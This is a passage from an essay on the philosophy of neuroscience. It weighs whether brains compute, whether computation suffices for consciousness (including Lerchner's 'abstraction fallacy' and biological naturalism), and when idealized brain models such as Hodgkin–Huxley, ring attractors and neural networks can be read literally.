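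Kirchhoff objects more specifically that the input-output rules modellers describe neurons as following "sit on the side of the computational model, not the target system" (quoted in Maley). Because these rules are idealized, he extends his conclusion about edge detection to computation in general, and holds that neuroscientists may model the brain as if it computed but should not attribute the computation to the brain. He makes the same complaint about neural messages and representations. When scientists find that a firing rate varies with some feature of the world and then say that the rate represents the feature, he argues, they idealize a statistical relation into one of meaning.

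Maley objects, as Egan did, that this argument would also show that computers do not compute. He thinks the problem extends beyond computers. If two branches of a circuit carry 2 and 3 amperes, the total current is 5 amperes. Addition is an operation on abstract numbers, but it would be strange to conclude that the current in the wire is not literally the sum of the currents in the branches.

Kirchhoff replies that he is not committed to anything so strong. A computer can approximate the Laplacian filter, just as it can calculate the gene frequencies that a model of an infinite population predicts, though it could never contain such a population. So he accepts that engineered machines compute, but denies that there is any evidence that nervous systems do.

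This reply weakens his original argument. If a laptop can compute by approximating, then the brain's failure to match a formula exactly doesn't show that it isn't computing. The argument also never applied to every computation, since the AND function has only four possible inputs and a working gate gives exactly the right output for each.

Kirchhoff's remaining claim is therefore about evidence, and the fly's compass is a good case for testing it. Experiments on the cells that move its bump of activity provide the kind of evidence that Piccinini's account requires, because they show both how the circuit works and what it does for the fly. Kirchhoff could answer that the neurons only excite and inhibit one another, and that "adding up turns" is our description. But the same could be said of a computer, whose transistors only switch one another on and off. The remaining difference is that engineers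 designed the transistors to compute, so the dispute comes down to whether evolution can give a circuit a function as an engineer can. Most biologists already say something like this about the heart, which they describe as having the function of pumping blood.

Danielle Williams, in the symposium that Haueis summarises, defends versions of computationalism that avoid the problems Chirimuuta raises. She takes computationalism to be the claim that at least part of cognition is computation. On a mechanistic account such as Piccinini's, or one that relies on analogy, a brain can compute without literally implementing the formal description in any neuroscientist's model. Someone who holds this view can accept every criticism of Marr and Hildreth's edge detector and still believe that V1 computes something. Williams also notes that a person can accept that the same computation could occur in different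 materials and still deny that present AI systems compute and have cognition in a strong sense.

These positions escape Chirimuuta's objections. The claim that the brain computes something is much easier to defend than the claim that it computes a particular function, but it is much less useful to an experimenter and implies nothing yet about minds.

### From computing to being conscious

Even if a brain computes, computing might be incidental to its having a mind, as giving off heat and using sugar are. Computational functionalism is the view that having a mind, or being conscious, consists in carrying out the right computation, whatever the physical material. A conscious being here means one that has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be it, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase.

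Putnam himself introduced the view in the 1960s, long before his argument about ordinary objects. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), who reject the view, reconstruct his reasoning in *From Maps to Metabolism*. The same program can run on very different machines, and the same psychological state can occur in very different animals, since an octopus and a person can presumably both be in pain. In both cases, what makes a state the state it is seems to be its role in the whole system. Putnam concluded that the best explanation is that psychological states are states of a program. Other explanations are possible, however. Clocks can also run on springs or quartz, and we don't infer from this that telling the time is a kind of program.

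Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement, published in the 1990s, is stronger because it does not rely on similarities between animals. Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one by one, until none are left, with chips that respond to every input by sending the same signals the neurons would have sent. You behave throughout as you would have otherwise, and you still say that coffee smells good and that your knee hurts.

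Chalmers argues that the final silicon brain would still have experience. If it had none, your experience must have either vanished all at once or faded as your neurons were replaced. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron out of 86 billion took you from full experience to none. If it faded, there was a stage at which you had only the faintest trace of a pain and sincerely described it as agony, although nothing was wrong with your reasoning. Chalmers finds both options implausible. He concludes that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kinds of experience, a principle he calls organizational invariance.

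The replacement argument makes a strong case against the idea that neurons matter just because of what they are made of. But computational functionalists also need the premise that the organisation the chips preserve is a computation. In *Could AI become conscious?*, Mitchell (2026) holds that one can be a functionalist without accepting this premise. He describes brains as performing operations such as tracking a heading or making a perceptual decision, but he does not think they do so through sequences of logical steps, as a digital computer does. A defender of this "non-computational functionalism" could accept the replacement argument in full and still doubt that a program running on an ordinary computer would be conscious.

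Computational functionalists also have to say how much of the organisation matters. Ma and Kanai give the example of a lookup table, a vast list that pairs every possible input with an answer. It could behave just as a person does while only finding the right line in the list. Most theorists think it would not be doing the same computation as a thinking system, so the right inputs and outputs cannot be enough.

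### Lerchner's abstraction fallacy

In March 2026 Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published an argument that no program could be conscious merely because of the computation it carries out. Readers downloaded it more than 28,000 times within six weeks, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, states that the conclusions are his own and not necessarily his employer's. His argument has five main premises:

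1. A physical system computes only relative to a matching between its physical states and abstract states, such as "1" or "red".
2. The abstract states are concepts, and a concept exists only in an agent that formed it from experience. A program that groups similar pictures can find a cluster of red ones, but with no experience of red behind it, the cluster is only a region in a mathematical space.
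3. Matter can settle into stable states by itself, as a transistor does when it holds at 5 volts, but only an agent can assign such states to a finite set of symbols. Lerchner calls the agent a mapmaker and the assignment "alphabetization".
4. Computation therefore requires a conscious agent to exist already. Functionalists think that physics leads to computation and computation to consciousness. Lerchner thinks that physics leads to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation.
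5. The meaning of a symbol has no effect on a machine. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would switch in the same way if the symbol stood for nothing. Experience does have effects, since a pain makes people say that they are hurt, so it must be a physical state.

Lerchner concludes that a computer can simulate a conscious mind but not be one. The abstraction fallacy is mistaking a description for the thing described, and it is closely related to reification. He allows that a synthetic machine might be conscious, but because of its physical make-up, not its program. Bishop and Nasuto agree with him and show that the idea is old. The writer Alfred Korzybski insisted in 1933 that the map is not the territory, and Searle remarked in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched.

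Lerchner argues that complexity alone does not make a computation conscious, just as making a map more detailed never turns it into the land. Some people expect consciousness to emerge from a sufficiently complex computation as wetness emerges from many water molecules, but he replies that wetness comes from what the molecules physically do. He also answers the objection that neural networks do not work with symbols. Ordinary chips store a network's values as numbers from a finite set, and he adds that even on an analog chip, calling a pattern of charge a "readout" already assigns it a meaning.

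He gives a similar answer to people who think a robot's body would supply what a program lacks. Sensors turn light and heat into numbers, the controller works on the numbers, and motors turn the results into movement. Connecting a program to a body in this way doesn't supply what it lacks, just as giving a weather model live data from instruments doesn't turn it into weather.

Lerchner replies to Piccinini with the example of a device that steps through a series of voltages. One person could read the voltages as a melody, another as the same melody backwards and a third as stock prices. Nothing in the voltages favours one reading, so he thinks that a mechanism alone cannot determine which computation it performs.

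Finally, he rejects the replacement argument because a chip that copies a neuron's electrical signals leaves out most of what a neuron does. He compares it to a mechanical heart, which pumps blood but does not release the hormones that a living heart releases. On his view, experience would fade as the chips went in because the surgeons would be removing the physical processes it consists of.

### How strong is the argument?

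Ma and Kanai have developed the fullest reply. They accept that labels depend on an observer, including those in the music example, and that no theory of consciousness should rest on labels. But they argue that Lerchner conflates choosing a label with choosing which parts and variables to study. The choice of label cannot be wrong, because calling a voltage "C sharp" or "40 dollars" makes no difference to what the device will do next. But a scientist who describes a circuit in terms of the wrong variables will predict effects that fail to appear when someone intervenes on it.

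The music example also leaves out what makes something a computing mechanism. A mechanism determines what would happen along many different paths, and a series of voltages is only one path. Chalmers made this point in reply to Putnam. Lerchner says that an engineer treats 2.0 and 2.1 volts as the same symbol although they are physically different. The next gate in the circuit also responds to both in almost the same way, even with no engineer present.

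Bishop and Nasuto maintain that this does not remove the observer, because physical facts alone do not determine where the system ends or which of its states to count as different. Ma and Kanai grant that scientists have to make these choices, but point out that this is true in every science. An anatomist has to decide where the heart ends and the arteries begin, but the heart would pump blood without any anatomist. I think Ma and Kanai have the better argument, but it shows only that some computational organisation exists independently of observers. They acknowledge that it does not show that such organisation is ever sufficient for consciousness.

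Lerchner's second premise, that every concept needs an experience behind it, is easier to resist. A functionalist would not accept it, because functionalists think that having a concept consists in being able to do certain things, such as sorting, inferring and imagining. Lerchner's argument that consciousness must come before computation depends on this premise, and he supports the premise mainly by describing how people acquire concepts. Even if people acquire the concept of red from seeing red things, it doesn't follow that nothing else could have it.

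The premise about causes applies to brains as much as to machines. A neuron fires because its voltage crosses a threshold, and a physiologist can explain the spike without mentioning pain. Lerchner would say that pain in the brain is a physical state with physical effects. A functionalist can say the same about a machine, where the pain would be the physical organisation of the chips. Choosing between these answers requires knowing which physical states are experiences, but Lerchner says his argument does not need a theory of consciousness.

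A simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar, but a simulated calculator really does add, and a simulated chess player plays chess. The photosynthesis example therefore cannot settle whether a simulated mind would be a mind, because that depends on whether having a mind is more like making sugar or more like doing arithmetic.

Lerchner's answer to the replacement argument also makes it hard to see how anyone could test his view. If hormones and other chemical signals affect what a neuron does to the rest of the brain, Chalmers's chips would have to reproduce those effects as well. The person would then still say "that hurts" at all the same moments, but on Lerchner's view they might feel no pain. That is possible, but it means that the same reports can occur with or without experience.

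### Tying minds to biology

Other critics of computational functionalism treat biology as essential to consciousness. Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our being living organisms, and that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?*, Ned Block thinks theorists have neglected the possibility that consciousness requires the biological processes beneath the brain's computations. In 2026, Seth, Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi wrote in *Nature* that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes.

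Mitchell agrees that current AI systems are probably not conscious but finds little evidence for the wider claim. The *Nature* article mentions chemical synapses, electromagnetic fields and metabolism as possible ingredients, but he says it does not explain why any of these should matter.

Chirimuuta also holds that only living things have minds. In the symposium on her book, Zed Adams and Jake Browning distinguish two arguments for this, which they call "too messy" and "too neat". According to the "too messy" argument, minds need the full complexity of biology. For instance, chemicals that act inside and around neurons affect attention and the control of action, and these processes are too entangled for any digital system to reproduce. According to the "too neat" argument, living systems do their work with far less energy than our best computers. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while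 a single chip used to train large AI models can draw several hundred.

The "too messy" argument works only if the entangled details make a difference to having a mind and a digital approximation would lose what matters about them. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations are a reason for caution, because a computer can use them to calculate a realistic nerve impulse even though they leave out every molecule. A defender of the argument would have to identify a process for which no such approximation is good enough.

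The "too neat" argument needs a premise linking efficiency to having a mind. Without one, it shows only that an artificial mind would use a lot of energy. A person whose brain used ten times as much energy would presumably still think and feel. The argument would be stronger if the brain's efficiency came from a physical organisation that minds require for some other reason.

Adams and Browning ask which argument Chirimuuta accepts and whether anyone can consistently accept both. The two arguments seem compatible, because a cell that uses the same molecules for several jobs at once may save energy by doing so, and this sharing also makes the cell hard to describe.

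Fleming (2026) argues in *Unconscious by default?*, as he and the philosopher Nick Shea have elsewhere, that whether mental functions need biological detail is an empirical question. Planning or imagination might turn out to depend on some overlooked feature of living tissue, and he finds it arbitrary to suppose that only consciousness could. He also objects that Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence so broadly, as performing functions of any kind, that any ability a scientist could measure in a machine counts as intelligence rather than as evidence of consciousness.

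Under his proposal, computational functionalists need to show that the functions associated with consciousness, such as monitoring one's own judgements or making information available across the whole brain, survive without the biological details. Defenders of biology need to find at least one case in which they do not. Even then, Fleming notes, engineers might one day reproduce the missing process in silicon, and defenders of biology would have to explain why the copy still lacked consciousness.

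## The cases compared: when a simplification is safe and when it misleads

All eight models left things out and made false assumptions, and each achieved something. They differ in how well the claims people later made about the brain have held up.

| Case | Left out | Assumed falsely | Achieved | Claimed about the brain | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex arc | What the animal was already doing | A reflex runs its course without affecting the rest of the body | Explained the knee jerk and competition between spinal reflexes | All behaviour, even thought, consists of reflexes | The spinal cord can produce a stepping rhythm without sensation |
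| Hodgkin–Huxley equations | The molecules of the membrane | Smooth currents; independent activation and inactivation of sodium | Predicted the impulse and, within 11 percent, its speed | The equations mirror the mechanism | Potassium channels have four voltage sensors, matching n⁴; sodium inactivation depends on activation |
| Averages and rings | Single spikes; differences between cells | Infinitely many neurons, alike and independent | Produced rhythms, simple memory and a compass | A ring of neurons stores the animal's heading; a good one needs many neurons | The fly has such a ring, with fewer than 50 compass neurons; shared noise does not average out |
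| Filters and normalization | The circuit around the cell | Fixed weights; one equation for a whole visual area | Predicted preferred angles and the effects of contrast and masks | Simple cells find edges; one operation recurs across the brain | Filters change with the test images; different circuits produce the same arithmetic |
| Bayesian reasoner | How neurons carry out the inference | Independent, bell-shaped errors; exact inference | Predicted how people weigh sight against touch | The brain stores priors and applies Bayes' rule | Neural uncertainty predicts monkeys' choices; direct evidence of stored priors is missing |
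| Free energy principle | Nearly all biological detail | The boundary makes inside and outside statistically independent | Gave perception and action one mathematical description | Markov blankets are the real boundaries of organisms and minds | The condition fails in simple coupled systems and around simulated spots |
| Artificial neural networks | Spikes, cell types, chemical signals | Identical weights across the image; learning by backpropagation | Predicted neurons and choices better than most earlier models | Networks see, navigate or think as animals do | Grid cells depended on the modellers' settings; Centaur could predict choices without the task |
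| Brain as computer | The cell's chemistry | A shared clock; connections that never change | Proved that nets of simple units can do logic | Psychology follows two-valued logic; a mind is a program | Spike rates and timing vary continuously; the fly's compass adds up turns |

Every case in the table has had some success, so success doesn't distinguish safe simplifications from misleading ones. Four questions distinguish them better, though their answers sometimes conflict for the same model.

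### Did the modellers know the assumption was false?

The original modellers usually acknowledged their simplifications. Sherrington called the simple reflex a fiction, and Hodgkin and Huxley doubted their own picture of the gates. This helped the modellers avoid being misled more than it helped their successors. Other scientists extended the reflex to the whole mind despite Sherrington's caution. McCulloch and Pitts overextended their own model, going from a theorem about idealized neurons to a claim about psychology in the same paper.

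Not knowing about a mechanism did not always make a model misleading. In 1952 nobody knew that the activation and inactivation of sodium channels depend on each other, but the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which treated them as independent, still predicted the squid axon's impulse.

Whether modellers know which results depend on an assumption matters more than whether they know the assumption is false. The researchers who trained networks to navigate chose the profile of the output units, and anyone could have checked that real place cells lack the surrounding ring. It was much harder to see that the lattice depended on that choice, and researchers had to train more than 11,000 networks to show how much.

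### Does the result survive when the assumption is relaxed?

Whether a simplification is safe depends on the claim it is used to support and the conditions it is applied to. Suppose a modeller assumes that neurons fluctuate independently when their fluctuations really have a correlation of 0.1. The expected value of a plain average over 10,000 neurons is the same either way, but the noise in that average is 32 times larger than the modeller thinks, so any claim about how precisely the neurons can signal will be badly wrong. Conditions matter when a model treats currents as smooth, which works for a squid axon but fails for a small patch of membrane with a hundred channels.

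Relaxing an assumption can also reveal a requirement that the assumption had hidden. A neural compass turned out not to need a large ring of neurons, but a ring of four works only if its connections are almost perfectly tuned.

Some assumptions have not yet been tested. One study found that vision networks still matched the brain when trained without labels, but it used backpropagation, so it did not test whether the match depends on that assumption.

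### Does anything besides a good fit tie a model part to a brain part?

A good fit to the data does not show which of a model's simplifications match the underlying mechanism. Hodgkin and Huxley could not tell from their model's fit that the exponent in n⁴ would match the four subunits of the potassium channel, or that the assumed independence of m and h would fail. X-ray crystallography later confirmed the four subunits, and recordings of gating charge showed that activation and inactivation are coupled.

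The fly's compass has the most evidence of this kind. Researchers watched the bump of activity move, shifted it by stimulating particular cells, and recovered the ring from the wiring alone. The pool in the normalization equation has a known counterpart in the fly's sense of smell but not in V1. Markov blankets have no such evidence in any organism.

However, this kind of evidence supports only the part of a model it concerns. Physiologists can trace every cell in the knee-jerk arc, so the reflex model has an excellent counterpart in the spinal cord, but that did not show that thinking consists of reflexes.

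### Would a rival model fit as well?

A rival that fits equally well limits what a model's success can show, though it does not make the model false. A table of remembered weights could combine sight and touch as well as Bayes' rule does. The difference of two Gaussians is almost the same filter as Marr and Hildreth's Laplacian. In Pearson's simulation, a spot's free energy rose and fell almost exactly with a simple measure of its shape.

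Some rival models are easy to eliminate. Turning the shaded disc upside down was enough to distinguish a prior about light from a prior about bumps. Eliminating others requires looking inside the system, as with the two clocks that show the same time. Sometimes the rival does not matter. For example, if psychologists use Centaur only to estimate how predictable people's choices are, they lose nothing if a very different model predicts those choices equally well.

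### Literal readings that proved right

A reader who answered all four questions cautiously would still have made mistakes. Reading a model too literally can produce a false discovery, but refusing to read it literally can delay a real one. Anyone who dismissed the ring of compass neurons as a mathematical convenience would have been wrong about the fly. In the early 1970s, prominent biophysicists wanted the word "channel" to imply nothing about mechanism, only a few years before a single channel was recorded.

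Some of these literal readings were better founded than others. A reader in 1952 who believed in exactly four gating particles would have been right by luck. There was more reason to believe in the ring, even before anyone had seen one, because theorists had worked out how a ring would behave and given experimenters specific predictions to test.

### Tools that are neither true nor false

The four questions assume that an idealization represents something about the brain, truly or falsely. Kirchhoff denies this. In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), he defends a form of scientific realism in which only some parts of a model describe the world. In *Author's Reply to Zoe Drayson*, he explains that most models combine idealized parts, which are mathematical tools that represent nothing in the target system, with other parts that may represent it.

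Kirchhoff's example is the Hardy–Weinberg model from genetics. If a gene has two variants, A and a, with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4, the model predicts that 36 percent of the population will have two copies of A, 48 percent will have one of each, and 16 percent will have two copies of a. These proportions then stay the same from one generation to the next. The model assumes random mating, no mutation, no migration, no selection and an infinite population. The assumption of an infinite population is usually seen as a useful falsehood, but Kirchhoff says it does not misrepresent real populations at all. It only removes chance from the calculation, which gives biologists a baseline. If a real population departs from the predicted proportions, something such as selection or non-random mating must be responsible.

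Zoe Drayson, a philosopher of cognitive science, asks how anyone could use the model to reason about real populations unless it represented them in some way. Kirchhoff answers that an idealization can serve as the "if" part of a conditional, as in "if the population were infinite and nothing disturbed it, the proportions would be these." Drayson replies that this works only if the "if" part means something. On a standard view, we understand a sentence by knowing its truth conditions, meaning what would make it true. She points out that Kirchhoff could keep the standard view of meaning by granting that idealizations have truth conditions, while still declining to call them true or false.

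Kirchhoff declines this offer. He thinks a model has no meaning apart from its use, and he compares an idealization to a hammer. In his view, only a scientist's use of the model can be accurate or misleading.

The Hardy–Weinberg example is a problem for this answer. In a population of 50, the rule predicts 24 organisms with one copy of each variant, but chance alone typically shifts that number by three or four, so finding 20 would be weak evidence of selection. In a population of 50,000, the rule predicts 24,000 and the typical chance variation is about 110. Finding 20,000, the same 40 percent, would be overwhelming evidence that something was disturbing the population. Chance still affects the population even though the model leaves it out, so a biologist has to ask how nearly the assumption of no chance holds there. That question makes sense only if the assumption is about the population.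 Kirchhoff could reply that the question concerns the model's application and not the model itself, but then his view and the usual one differ mainly in whether they assign the question to the model or to its application.

The Hodgkin–Huxley case raises a further difficulty for Kirchhoff's view. Hodgkin and Huxley assumed four particles, and assumed that m and h were independent, for convenience. Later evidence supported the first assumption and contradicted the second, so both must have been claims about the membrane. Kirchhoff could answer that they were hypotheses rather than idealizations, because nobody yet knew that either was false. But then an assumption would lose its truth conditions when someone discovered that it was false, even though the equation had not changed.

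Kirchhoff makes a better-supported point about the theory behind a model. Drayson suggested that a theory can be true even if most of its models misrepresent the world. Kirchhoff distinguishes models embedded in a theory from models that stand alone. Newtonian mechanics supports a model of two planets, but he doubts that the sciences of mind and brain have a comparable theory. Most of the cases in the table fit his view. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations are a partial exception, since the physics of circuits supports their account of charge and voltage. This may be one reason why the voltage is the safest part of that model to read literally, while the fitted gates are less safe.

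### Can the false parts be peeled off?

Kirchhoff's account requires that we can tell a model's idealized parts from the rest. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues that for many of the best models we cannot. He finds the opposite assumption throughout the philosophy of science, including in Strevens, Weisberg, and Kaplan and Craver. They suppose that a good model explains through its accurate parts and that its inaccurate parts distort only what is irrelevant. For this to hold, we must be able to separate the real system's relevant features from its irrelevant ones, separate the model's accurate parts from its inaccurate ones, and match the accurate parts to the relevant features.

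Rice's main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. Its derivation assumes that the molecules take up no space, exert no forces on one another and have statistically independent velocities. Physicists need these assumptions to use the bell curve. Without them there would be no calculation, so removing them would not leave a smaller, accurate law. Rice concludes that the distortion is holistic, meaning that it pervades the whole model.

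He adds that idealizations often distort features that matter. Chance affects the evolution of every real population, but the Hardy–Weinberg model leaves it out, so the model is inaccurate about something relevant.

If the false parts are inseparable from the rest of a model, something else has to explain why such models work. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, appeals to universality, the fact that physically very different systems can behave alike on a large scale. One model of flowing liquids consists of point particles that hop along a hexagonal grid in six directions and turn by 60 degrees when they collide. No liquid is like that, yet the model reproduces many patterns of real flow. Renormalization, a mathematical technique, shows which small-scale details do not affect the large-scale pattern.

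Among the brain models, normalization looks most like a case of universality, because one equation fits several different circuits. But these fits do not explain why the differences between the circuits should not matter, whereas renormalization does explain this for liquids. The ring of compass neurons comes closer to having such an explanation. The mathematics shows why any network that settles equally well at every position around the ring can hold a heading, whatever its cells are made of. The networks trained to navigate are a warning that details can matter, since apparently minor ones decided whether grids formed.

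### Checking without removing

Luo and Chua deny that scientists can check an idealization only by removing it and seeing what remains. If that were the only way, Rice's argument would be alarming. Luo and Chua say scientists justify an idealized model by showing that it is close enough, in the respects that matter for their purpose, to something they have reason to think is more realistic. Scientists can then keep using the simpler model.

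The ideal gas law shows how this works. The van der Waals equation adds two numbers for each gas, one for the attraction between molecules and one for the space they occupy:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

If a and b are zero, the van der Waals equation becomes the ideal gas law. For one mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) at 27°C, the ideal law gives a pressure only 0.4 percent higher than the van der Waals equation in a 25-litre container, but 11 percent higher in a one-litre container. The van der Waals equation is more realistic, though it still treats molecules as hard spheres, and we can use it to check where the ideal law is accurate. Luo and Chua make a similar point about phase transitions, such as boiling. Rice cites physicists and philosophers who hold that these calculations need infinitely many particles, while Luo and Chua cite later work arguing that a large finite number is enough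 to account for phase transitions.

Luo and Chua accept that some assumptions are too entangled to adjust one at a time, and they propose comparing the model with a model of another kind. For example, physicists first described black holes by solving Einstein's equations for perfectly symmetrical cases. The solutions contained singularities, where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite, and many physicists suspected that the symmetry had produced them. They could not check by dropping the symmetry, because the equations were then too hard to solve. From 1965, Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved that singularities arise under very general conditions, using a method that did not require solving the equations or assuming the symmetry. Their theorems define a singularity differently, as a place where the path of a particle or a ray of light cannot continue, but Luo and Chua think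 the two definitions are close enough for the theorems to support the older models.

Neuroscientists have made both kinds of check. Noorman and colleagues analysed small rings directly, rather than removing neurons from an infinite ring until it failed, and found a different condition under which a small ring could hold any heading. Rice is right about the entanglement in the case of the sodium current. Hodgkin and Huxley estimated the rates for m and h by assuming that the two are independent, so nobody can drop the assumption and keep the rates. Armstrong and Bezanilla could still test the assumption by measuring a small current that the equations leave out.

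Luo and Chua also count agreement with measurement as a check, though they acknowledge that some readers will find this too permissive. The networks that predicted a mouse's recordings with few grid cells among their units suggest that this check is limited. Agreement with a measurement supports a claim about the measured quantity, but it may be very weak evidence about the parts that produced it.

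### Models that carry the marks of handling

Luo and Chua's method depends on having something more realistic to compare a model with. Chirimuuta objects that in brain science, investigators have also shaped the measurements. They simplify in their equations but also in the laboratory, as with Pavlov's harness and Sherrington's spinal dogs. Chirimuuta's *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things* describes scientific knowledge as the product of an interaction between researchers and the things they study. Even a laboratory animal is partly an artefact, because people bred it to make certain causes easier to see.

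Chirimuuta's haptic realism, which compares scientific knowledge to knowledge by touch, goes together with formal idealism, the view that the patterns in our models are not structures that the brain has independently of us. She contrasts this with formal realism, the view that science at its best is like a clear window onto nature. On her account, idealized models succeed because the brain is too complicated to control or understand without simplifying it. Whether a simplification is acceptable depends on how well the model predicts, how easy it is to calculate with, and what people want to use it for.

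This view explains much of the table, from the "normal" knee jerk of a standard test to the V1 filter that changes with the test pictures. Chirimuuta also asks whether newer computational models still abstract away from the brain's constant change. Several models in the table explicitly do, because their weights or connections are fixed. Chirimuuta observes that even the more recent models of the motor cortex, which describe how activity changes from moment to moment, reduce that change to fixed laws and parameters.

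Her critics accept much of this but dispute what follows from it. Haueis summarises two objections that Drayson raised in the 2026 symposium on *The Brain Abstracted*. One is that a complicated, irregular brain is no obstacle to realism, since a realist can accept complicated, irregular theories if they give us knowledge of the world. This objection shows that realism is possible, but it gives little support to the eight models compared here, which are mostly simple and regular.

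Drayson's other objection is stronger. Whether the evidence supports a result is a separate question from how scientists reached it, so practical goals and laboratory interference may shape a discovery without making the result any less true of the brain. The cases show ways to check whether a result holds despite these influences. Estimating the filters of V1 cells from two kinds of picture, for example, separated the part of each filter that depended on the pictures from the part that did not. Hodgkin and Huxley's voltage clamp was highly artificial, since it prevented the impulse they wanted to explain, but the numbers they obtained with it predicted the impulse in an axon left free to fire. The fly's ring appears both in living flies under a microscope and in wiring maps of dead ones, two methods that disturb the brain in very different ways.

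Alexandros Constantinou and colleagues raise a different objection, that Chirimuuta cannot stay neutral about everything. She prefers to remain agnostic about whether an "ideal pattern", such as the simple cell, represents anything in reality. But she also says that scientists interact with brains. Interaction involves causes, and those causes either exist independently of our minds or they do not. Saying that brains literally have neurons is also in tension with treating neurons as ideal patterns. The objection does not refute haptic realism, but it means that haptic realists have to take some things literally, and an electrode and the cell it touches are obvious candidates.

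Burnston (2024), in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, finds the same difficulty elsewhere in the book. Chirimuuta says without qualification that the brain could not be a computer and that computers could not be conscious. If all descriptions of the brain belong to some simplifying framework, these claims should too, and it is unclear why they would be truer than the descriptions she rejects. Burnston also objects that her frameworks are too static. Researchers took up the reflex again in modern theories of learning from reward after its framework had disappeared, and many neuroscientists now use "computation" for smoothly changing activity as well as for step-by-step programs.

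It is still hard to say how much of a realist Chirimuuta is. Figdor, in *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, places her between realism and the view that we construct the objects of science, and much nearer to the latter. Coelho Mollo, in *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism*, argues that she should move toward realism. If describing brain states as representations explains so much, he says, we should cautiously believe that such representations exist. Chirimuuta replied that she is a realist "at heart" but resists this step because philosophers usually try to justify the notion of representation by reducing it to more basic sciences, and she wants psychology and neuroscience to use their terms on their own authority.

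In 2026 she answered the symposium's seven commentaries in one article, *Responses to commentaries*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the article groups the replies under the epistemology of science, metaphysical concerns, and the relations between science, technology and philosophy. She had already partly answered Drayson in earlier writing, where she argues that no science meets the traditional realist's standard of representing things exactly as they are apart from us, so falling short of it is not a defect. This argument works against a realist who demands a perfect match, but it is less effective against one who claims only that the fly has a ring of compass neurons, and who can say which experiments would have shown otherwise.

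### What makes a simplification productive

If usefulness helps justify a simplification, we need to know what makes a simplification useful. Haueis reports that Nedah Nemati, in the same symposium, thinks this depends on how a particular experiment works and what it allows researchers to do. Nemati proposes that the material properties of a tool, such as a Skinner box (a cage in which an animal's lever presses are easy to count) or a data-processing program, make a simplification productive by letting neuroscientists work efficiently.

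Some simplifications last because they make research efficient. The voltage clamp lasted because it turned a runaway process into a steady current that researchers could measure. The linear map between a network and a brain is popular partly because it can be fitted to any network and any set of recordings. Pavlov's soundproofed laboratory was efficient too, but its decades of orderly results supported a mistaken theory of the mind. We therefore can't judge from a simplification's efficiency whether it is safe to read literally.

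It may even make the mistake more likely, because researchers have a reason to keep using a measure that is easy to obtain. In the same symposium, Nicolás Hinrichs gives an example from psychotherapy. Some researchers record the brain activity of a therapist and a patient at the same time and take synchrony between the two as a sign that the therapy is working. Synchrony gives them a single number to compare across sessions. Haueis reports Hinrichs's warning that researchers can settle for this number instead of asking the harder question of what happened between the two people when their brains were synchronized.
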